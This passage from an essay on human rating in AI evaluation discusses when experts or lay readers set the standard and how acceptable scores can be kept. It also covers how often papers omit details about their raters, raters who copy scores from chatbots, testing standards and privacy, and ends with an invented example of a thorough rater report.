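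An examiner marking short answers meets both conditions quite well. The same mistakes recur from script to script, and during training the examiner learns the agreed mark soon after giving their own. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marking answers about computer commands reached an intraclass correlation of 0.95. Essays are less regular, and the feedback examiners get on their essay marks is only as good as the senior examiners' judgement.

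Clinicians see how their own patients react during a session, but when they rate a chatbot's reply, they never learn what the user did after reading it. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. Another said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Even with their own patients, clinicians find some outcomes very hard to predict. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinical judgement of suicide risk was only slightly better than chance.

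The same clinician may still be an excellent judge of other parts of the reply. Dosing and drug interactions follow known rules, so the clinician can check a reference to see whether a dose is wrong or a drug combination is dangerous. It is therefore reasonable to rely on clinicians to identify factual errors while treating their ratings of a reply's long-term benefit as informed opinion. Following up with the people who received the replies would give better evidence of benefit, and could eventually give clinicians the feedback they now lack.

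### When lay readers set the standard

For some constructs, the right measure is how lay readers respond. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients understand a leaflet about a new medicine. A pharmacist can check that the dose is right but already knows what the leaflet is supposed to mean. If patients misread the instructions, the instructions are unclear, even if the pharmacist thinks otherwise.

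The lay panel has to resemble the real readers, since graduates recruited online may easily follow a medicine leaflet that confuses patients who read poorly. Asking panel members when they would take the tablets is also better than asking how clear the leaflet is, because readers can be sure they understood it and be wrong. For qualities such as whether a reply makes someone feel understood, the recipient's rating is more direct evidence than an expert's guess at how they felt.

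Lay people also look for different things than experts do. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users to write criteria for AI answers about nutrition and about teaching maths. The lay users had sought expert help in the field before. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks, first from the request alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer. Five language models wrote criteria for the same tasks.

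The experts' criteria concerned facts, likely misconceptions and long-term benefit. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was usable and well presented, and the models mostly wrote procedural checks that the answer followed the request. After seeing an answer, experts added criteria in response to its errors and lay users in response to its gaps, but the models did neither. Experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria about features already in the answer, so a flawed answer can shape the standard used to judge it. This is a good reason to have experts write their criteria before they see any answers.

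The main objection to lay judgement is that people can prefer an answer that is wrong. The WMT crowdworkers gave last place to the human translation that professionals ranked first, and the Danish volunteers trusted novice surgeons about as readily as experienced ones. In mental health, a person with a delusion may well like a reply that confirms it, but such a reply is unsafe under Reese and colleagues' criteria regardless.

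This objection rules out lay preference as a measure of accuracy or safety, but developers can still use lay readers to measure comprehension. They can have experts reject the answers with serious errors first, then test the rest on lay readers, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a dangerous mistake. Szymanski and colleagues also recommend using experts, lay users and models at different stages, but their study compared the criteria and did not test whether the staged procedure picks better answers.

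### Keeping more than one acceptable score

If a disagreement persists and each side has good reasons, averaging the scores can produce one that nobody supports. Suppose five psychiatrists give a reply 2 for boundaries and five give it 4, so the benchmark score is 3. An AI grader that gives 3 matches the benchmark perfectly, while one that gives 4 is a point off, even though half the panel gave that score.

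Barbara Plank argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that disagreement between raters is often a real property of the task, and that researchers should preserve it instead of treating it all as noise. Luke Guerdan and colleagues apply this idea to AI graders in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A rater may consider both 3 and 4 reasonable scores, but most studies make the rater choose one. Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every score they would accept. In their experiments, AI graders selected using forced choices sometimes performed up to 31% worse than those selected using these sets of scores.

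Rubrics can vary in the same way. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and pairs differed by 3.6 items. In a later comparison, reviewers classified 96% of the pairs as closely aligned or as different but valid.

Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts should state their clinical approach before they start rating, so that each score is labelled with the rater's approach. A crisis hotline could then test its chatbot against psychiatrists whose approach suits the hotline's work. No approach is the obvious choice for a general chatbot, because its users may be in crisis or just curious.

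Accepting any score that a rater gave makes results harder to compare across studies. On a five-point scale, an AI grader that scores at random gives an acceptable score 20% of the time if only one score is acceptable, but 60% if three are. Larger panels usually produce larger sets of acceptable scores, so the same AI grader could look better in one study only because more people rated the work. A careless rating also counts as acceptable unless researchers find and remove it.

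Estimating a spread of opinion also takes more raters. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, and a split between two people can't show whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them holds a rare view. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting an AI grader's results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they did not. Researchers could then at least compare results on the cases where experts agreed, though these will tend to be easier.

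This approach is harder to use in exams, because each pupil needs one mark. An exam board can legitimately choose between two defensible readings of an essay and train its markers to follow that choice. High agreement afterwards shows that the markers learned to follow it, but the board still has to justify the choice.

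## What studies leave out about their raters

Many studies leave out who their raters were or how they worked. Readers need those details to start working out whether low agreement came from carelessness, poor instructions or professional disagreement, and whether high agreement came from a shared bias.

### How often the details are missing

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main venues for research on language technology. One paper may use several groups of people for different jobs, so the study counted 2,667 separate tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote something. The table shows the share of these tasks for which the papers did not report each detail.

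| Detail | Missing, 2018–2021 | Missing, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the raters | 13% | 8% |
| Total number of raters | 51% | 32% |
| Number of raters per piece | 31% | 37% |
| Training | 87% | 79% |
| Command of the language | 82% | 74% |
| Payment | 63% | 37% |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 77% | 76% |
| Instructions full enough to repeat the task | 80% | 60% |

Reporting has improved on most points, but recent papers leave out the number of raters per piece more often than older ones did. Papers that used people to evaluate AI output also gave fewer details than papers that used them to build datasets. Some researchers will have trained their raters without saying so, so a missing detail doesn't prove that they skipped a step.

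The percentages are approximate because a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the people's agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. This is the unequal comparison described earlier, and the model matched individual people only 74.8% of the time. The team also excluded the papers with the most confusing tasks from this check. Reporting in other papers may be worse, because the team selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation.

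Details about raters are of limited use if a study doesn't report what they were judging. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at two specialist conferences on computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as clarity. They didn't define the quality in 279 of these evaluations, didn't give the question that raters answered in 311, and didn't name the quality in 98. They used "fluency" with 15 different meanings, some of which included grammar or content.

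Howcroft and colleagues did not count how often papers failed to describe the raters. Their list of what a paper should report at minimum covers the AI system, the qualities being rated and the instructions, but not who did the rating. In 2023 Anja Belz and colleagues looked for human evaluations that other researchers could repeat. Only 13% of the papers they considered had an evaluation that was practical to repeat and for which enough information could be obtained.

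Reports of human baselines, where people do the same task as an AI system instead of rating its work, have similar gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. A claim that a model beats people is hard to interpret without knowing how long the people had.

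The human preference data that developers use to train chatbots may be no better documented. HumanSignal's *Why some training data needs subject-matter experts, not annotators* describes the company's analysis of 24 papers on such data. Only six recorded who made the judgements, and none checked whether disagreements between raters were stable. This is weak evidence, because HumanSignal sells expert annotation and does not list the papers or explain how it chose them.

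In their review of 65 essay-scoring studies, Li and colleagues don't say how many gave too little evidence about the reliability of the human scores. Their tables sort the studies by the students' education and first language, the type of rubric and the AI model, but not by anything about the raters. Readers therefore cannot use the review to check whether AI graders agree more with trained raters than with untrained ones.

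### Two benchmarks with missing information

If a dataset's original documentation doesn't describe the raters, hundreds of later papers that reuse the data may not either. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an article about labelled training data, notes that researchers are often expected to use a standard public dataset, and that textbooks and papers tend to skip over how people made it.

Sometimes the information exists but a later paper leaves it out. SummEval, for example, has separate scores from experts and crowdworkers, and the two sets give very different agreement figures. Narayanan wanted to compare the data with figures Elangovan and colleagues published in 2025, but couldn't tell from the caption which panel of raters those figures came from.

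Narayanan calculated Krippendorff's alpha for both panels to work out which one's ratings Elangovan and colleagues had used. Their paper reported 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. The experts' scores gave 0.554 and 0.397, while the crowd's gave 0.499 and 0.485, so the reported figures almost certainly came from the experts. The calculation required every rater's individual scores, and another public version of SummEval contains only a single average for each summary.

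Narayanan also checked 13 datasets that researchers use to test AI graders to see whether any others would allow the same comparison between panels. Four clearly had at least two identifiable groups of raters, one had them in part, and eight did not. Only SummEval met enough of the other requirements for a summary-by-summary comparison. Some of those requirements, such as having work from several AI systems, were specific to Narayanan's analysis, so a dataset could fail them and still describe its raters well.

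Other datasets omit information about disagreement. ChaosNLI, a collection of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, gives the number of people who chose each answer but not who chose what. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain ratings of chatbot answers, keep only the three ratings that agree most out of up to five. If five people rated an answer 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the published ratings would be 4, 4 and 5, and users of the data would not see that two people thought the answer was poor. Any reliability calculated from these filtered ratings will be too high.

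The missing information about raters may never have been public for ASAP, a collection of American school essays from a 2012 competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored on the website Kaggle. Li and colleagues cite another review of language models as essay graders, in which 14 of the 29 studies used ASAP.

The competition files contain more detail about the scoring than about the raters. They include the rubrics, the separate scores of the first and second rater, and the rules for combining these into a final score. But the "rater 1" column may contain scores from more than one person, and the files have no code for each individual, so they can't be used to estimate whether some raters were more severe than others. The files also don't give the raters' credentials, training or qualification test results. The essays came from state testing programmes, so the raters had probably trained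 and qualified much as raters in Texas do, but that is a guess based on common practice.

Narayanan excluded ASAP from the analysis, partly because published accounts describe neither separate groups of raters nor enough raters per essay. Li and colleagues found that studies using standard collections such as ASAP tended to report higher agreement than studies of classroom essays. The raters of the standard collections may have been more consistent, or the essays may have been in the language models' training data. The lack of information about the raters makes the first explanation harder to test.

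### What each omission puts in doubt

If a paper doesn't say where its raters came from, readers can't tell whether they were independent of the people whose system they judged. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data, authors served as raters for their own papers in 251 tasks, about 9%. The team suspects that papers often fail to mention this, so the true figure may be higher. An author who recognises their own system's output may score it generously without meaning to. The source of the raters also limits whom the results apply to, since students at one university may judge differently from the patients or pupils a system will serve.

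Missing credentials undermine any claim that an AI grader performs like an expert. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but this figure includes 1,061 tasks that the extracting model classified as needing no special knowledge, even if the paper said little about the people who did them. Without those, papers gave some level of expertise for 1,245 tasks, or 47% of the total. The model was also instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts, so a paper could get credit for reporting both expertise and education without naming a degree or showing that anyone scored accurately.

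Raters' language proficiency is also a qualification, and an essential one for judging translations, but studies did not report it for three-quarters of recent tasks.

When a paper doesn't report how its raters were trained, it is hard to tell whether a gap between experts and amateurs comes from expertise. Suppose dietitians agree with one another about some advice and crowdworkers do not. If the dietitians spent a morning discussing the rubric while the crowdworkers only read a page of instructions, that discussion may explain the difference. The same problem arises when an AI grader's instructions include scored examples that some of the human raters never saw, as in the empathy study.

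If a paper doesn't mention a qualification test, readers can't tell whether its results apply to crowdworkers in general or only to those who passed one, as in Attali's experiment. The pass mark and the number of attempts also matter.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data can't show how common such tests are. They looked at whether papers described any screening of crowdworkers, and papers did so for roughly three in five tasks that used them. But their instructions to the model include an example in which accepting only people from certain countries counts as screening, and where people live is no evidence that they score accurately.

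How good an agreement figure is depends on the number of raters per piece. Suppose an AI grader's scores correlate at 0.60 with the human scores, and a single rater's reliability is 0.50. If each human score came from one rater, the highest possible correlation is 0.71, and dividing 0.60 by 0.71 gives 0.85 as the AI grader's correlation with the average score of the whole pool of raters. If each human score was the average of five raters, the highest possible correlation is 0.91, and the same division gives 0.66. A typical human rater's correlation with the pool average would be 0.71, so a published figure of 0.60 could mean that the AI grader is better than a typical rater or worse, depending on how many raters scored each piece.

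Researchers may also discard answers the raters disagreed on, which can make an AI grader look more accurate. Suppose two raters agree on 600 of 1,000 answers, and an AI grader matches 80% of those scores and 40% of the final scores for the other 400. It matches 64% overall, but a paper that kept only the agreed answers would report 80%. For about three-quarters of tasks, the papers that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined described no method of resolving disagreements. These include tasks where the researchers averaged the scores, which is reasonable if they report it.

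Knowing what raters were paid and how long they took helps to show whether low agreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than haste. A rater who earns 10 cents per item makes $6 an hour by spending a minute on each and $12 by spending half a minute, so a flat fee rewards haste. Papers gave an exact rate of pay for only 28% of the tasks. Timings are even more useful because they can point to haste directly, as they did in Badawi and colleagues' mental health study.

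### Raters who use AI

If raters get their scores from a chatbot, the benchmark is no longer human. iMerit's *Expert Data Annotation* cites a 2023 case study of people writing summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform where Attali had recruited. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues, who ran the study, estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned against applying the estimate to other kinds of task, and iMerit repeats the warning, although it sells expert annotation and so stands to gain from doubts about crowdworkers.

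Choosing a score takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to use AI. Their AI use is also harder to detect, because a score has no writing style. There is little basis for assuming that the rate of AI use among raters is either 40% or zero, and chatbots have become much more common since 2023.

Raters who copy their scores from an AI model could greatly inflate a study's agreement figure. Suppose that raters copy from the model being tested on 40% of pieces, and judge the rest themselves, matching the model half the time. The published agreement would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, although the model agrees with human judgement only 50% of the time. Copying from a different model would raise the figure less, but could still raise it because different models often give similar scores. Averaging more raters wouldn't help, since those who consult the same model share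 its errors.

Researchers can ask raters afterwards whether they used AI, if they promise that an honest answer won't affect anyone's pay. They can also have raters work under supervision, or in software that records how long each score took. None of these methods is certain to work, but a paper should still report what the researchers did, because otherwise readers can't tell whether they considered the problem.

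A notice on the Amazon Mechanical Turk website announced that the service would close permanently on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full time after an illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, that the work typically paid badly, and that many who did it had few other options. This is one worker's account, but it suggests that "crowdworkers" may include people with years of practice at such tasks.

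Researchers had already been moving away from crowdworkers. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data, the share of tasks that were crowdsourced fell from 47% in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the share for students, hired assistants, experts and similar groups rose from 32% to 53%. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, nobody can repeat an old experiment with the same pool of workers. If a paper's only description of its raters is that they came from there, nobody can go back and examine that group.

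### What testing organisations have to document

Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition says test developers should specify how they select, train, qualify and monitor scorers, and how they check whether scoring drifts over time. Where scoring involves judgement, they should also provide evidence that scorers agree. Most of the details that language technology papers leave out about their raters are on this list.

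Texas leaves some details, such as its pass mark, out of its public description, but an outsider can still learn more about how it prepares its raters than about the raters behind many AI benchmarks. One likely reason is that pupils and parents can challenge a test score, whereas nobody's grade depends on a benchmark in a research paper. That is a weaker excuse when someone later cites the paper's agreement figure as a reason to let an AI grader mark real exams.

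The 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues is the source of the common rule that QWK should reach 0.70. Its second rule, which researchers mention less often, is that agreement between the machine and a human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans. If two raters agree at 0.85, an engine at 0.72 passes the first rule but fails the second. Researchers can apply the second rule only if at least some essays have two human scores.

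The second rule is easier to pass when the human raters are poor, because a machine looks better relative to raters who make more random errors, as in Loukina and colleagues' simulation. The 0.70 minimum limits this effect, but evidence of the raters' accuracy would be a better safeguard.

AI researchers have begun to write similar rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use during the test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report recruitment, numbers, training, expertise, language, pay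 and quality control for every task.

It isn't clear how much checklists change what papers report. In 2022, the main conferences on language technology introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported, and compared the trend before and after the checklist. The score had been rising steadily since 2018. It rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before.

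The checklist may still have helped, because there was no comparison group and the earlier rise might have slowed without it. A similar checklist at another conference in 2021 may also have changed habits before 2022. But the results give little evidence that asking authors to think about annotation is enough. Editors and reviewers might have more effect if they refused papers that don't describe their raters, though nobody in this research has tested that.

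### Cost and privacy

Researchers who already have this information can report it in little time and space. The number of raters, their training and their pay fit into a paragraph, and the full instructions can go in an appendix. Leaving these details out makes more work for readers. Even in their final round, after plenty of practice, Howcroft and colleagues needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper to find and classify details of the evaluations. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding 72 tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 a task. Much of that paid for double coding and discussion, which they needed partly because the papers were ambiguous.

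Other details do cost money to report, because researchers have to collect extra scores. Having a second rater score every piece doubles the cost of rating. Having the second rater score only a random sample is cheaper, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70 on 100 essays, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.79. That range is too wide for a precise correction, but a sample of this size would still reveal raters who barely agree.

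The privacy objection is stronger. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that calls for fuller reporting shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. They also reproduce parts of a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting, which shows how hard it is to balance detail against privacy. Fourteen people labelled attacks in online comments, with three people labelling each comment. The paper describes how they were recruited, screened and trained, and reports that all three agreed on only 49% of comments. These details let readers see that the disagreement persisted despite careful preparation, so some comments were probably hard to classify.

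The same paper gives the workers' nationalities, genders, age bands and languages, and lists several ethnic or regional identities each named by only one of the 14 workers. A colleague might recognise someone from these details. Yet a person's background can affect what they consider an attack, so the paper would be harder to interpret without them.

Most studies of AI graders can describe their raters without identifying them. Training, pass marks, pay and the number of scores per piece reveal almost nothing about individuals because they describe the procedure. If each rater is given a code instead of a name, other researchers can estimate how harshly each one grades. Small expert panels need more care, since a psychiatrist's specialty, city and years of practice may be enough to reveal who they are. Ranges such as "8 to 20 years in practice" are safer, and researchers can ask raters beforehand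 what they are willing to have published.

### A model report

The following report covers an invented study, in which researchers tested an AI grader on 600 history essays by 16-year-olds.

> Raters scored each essay from 0 to 5 for its use of evidence. The researchers advertised through a teachers' association, and 20 people applied. All had a history degree and had taught the subject for at least two years (median six). None had taught the pupils or worked on the AI grader, and the grader's developers had never seen the raters' scores. Applicants trained online for three hours with the rubric and 15 scored essays. They then had one attempt at a test of 40 other essays, which two senior examiners had scored together. To pass, they had to match at least 26 scores exactly and miss no more than two by two points or more. Twelve passed and did all the scoring. The appendix contains the rubric,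 the instructions and the training essays. Two raters scored each essay without seeing each other's scores or the AI grader's. The researchers varied the pairs to compare all 12 raters' severity. Each rater scored about 100 essays, took a median of six minutes per essay and earned $30 an hour, including training. The benchmark score is the average of the two raters' scores, except on 48 essays where they differed by two points or more and a senior examiner's score replaced the average. The researchers excluded no essays. Agreement, measured by QWK, was 0.71 between two raters, 0.68 between the AI grader and individual raters, and 0.74 between the AI grader and the benchmark. Raters had promised not to use AI. In a survey afterwards, which kept their names from readers and did not affect pay, one said they had used a chatbot on 14 essays, and another rater scored those again before the analysis.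 The public data contain every individual score and its timing under a code for each rater, but no names or schools.
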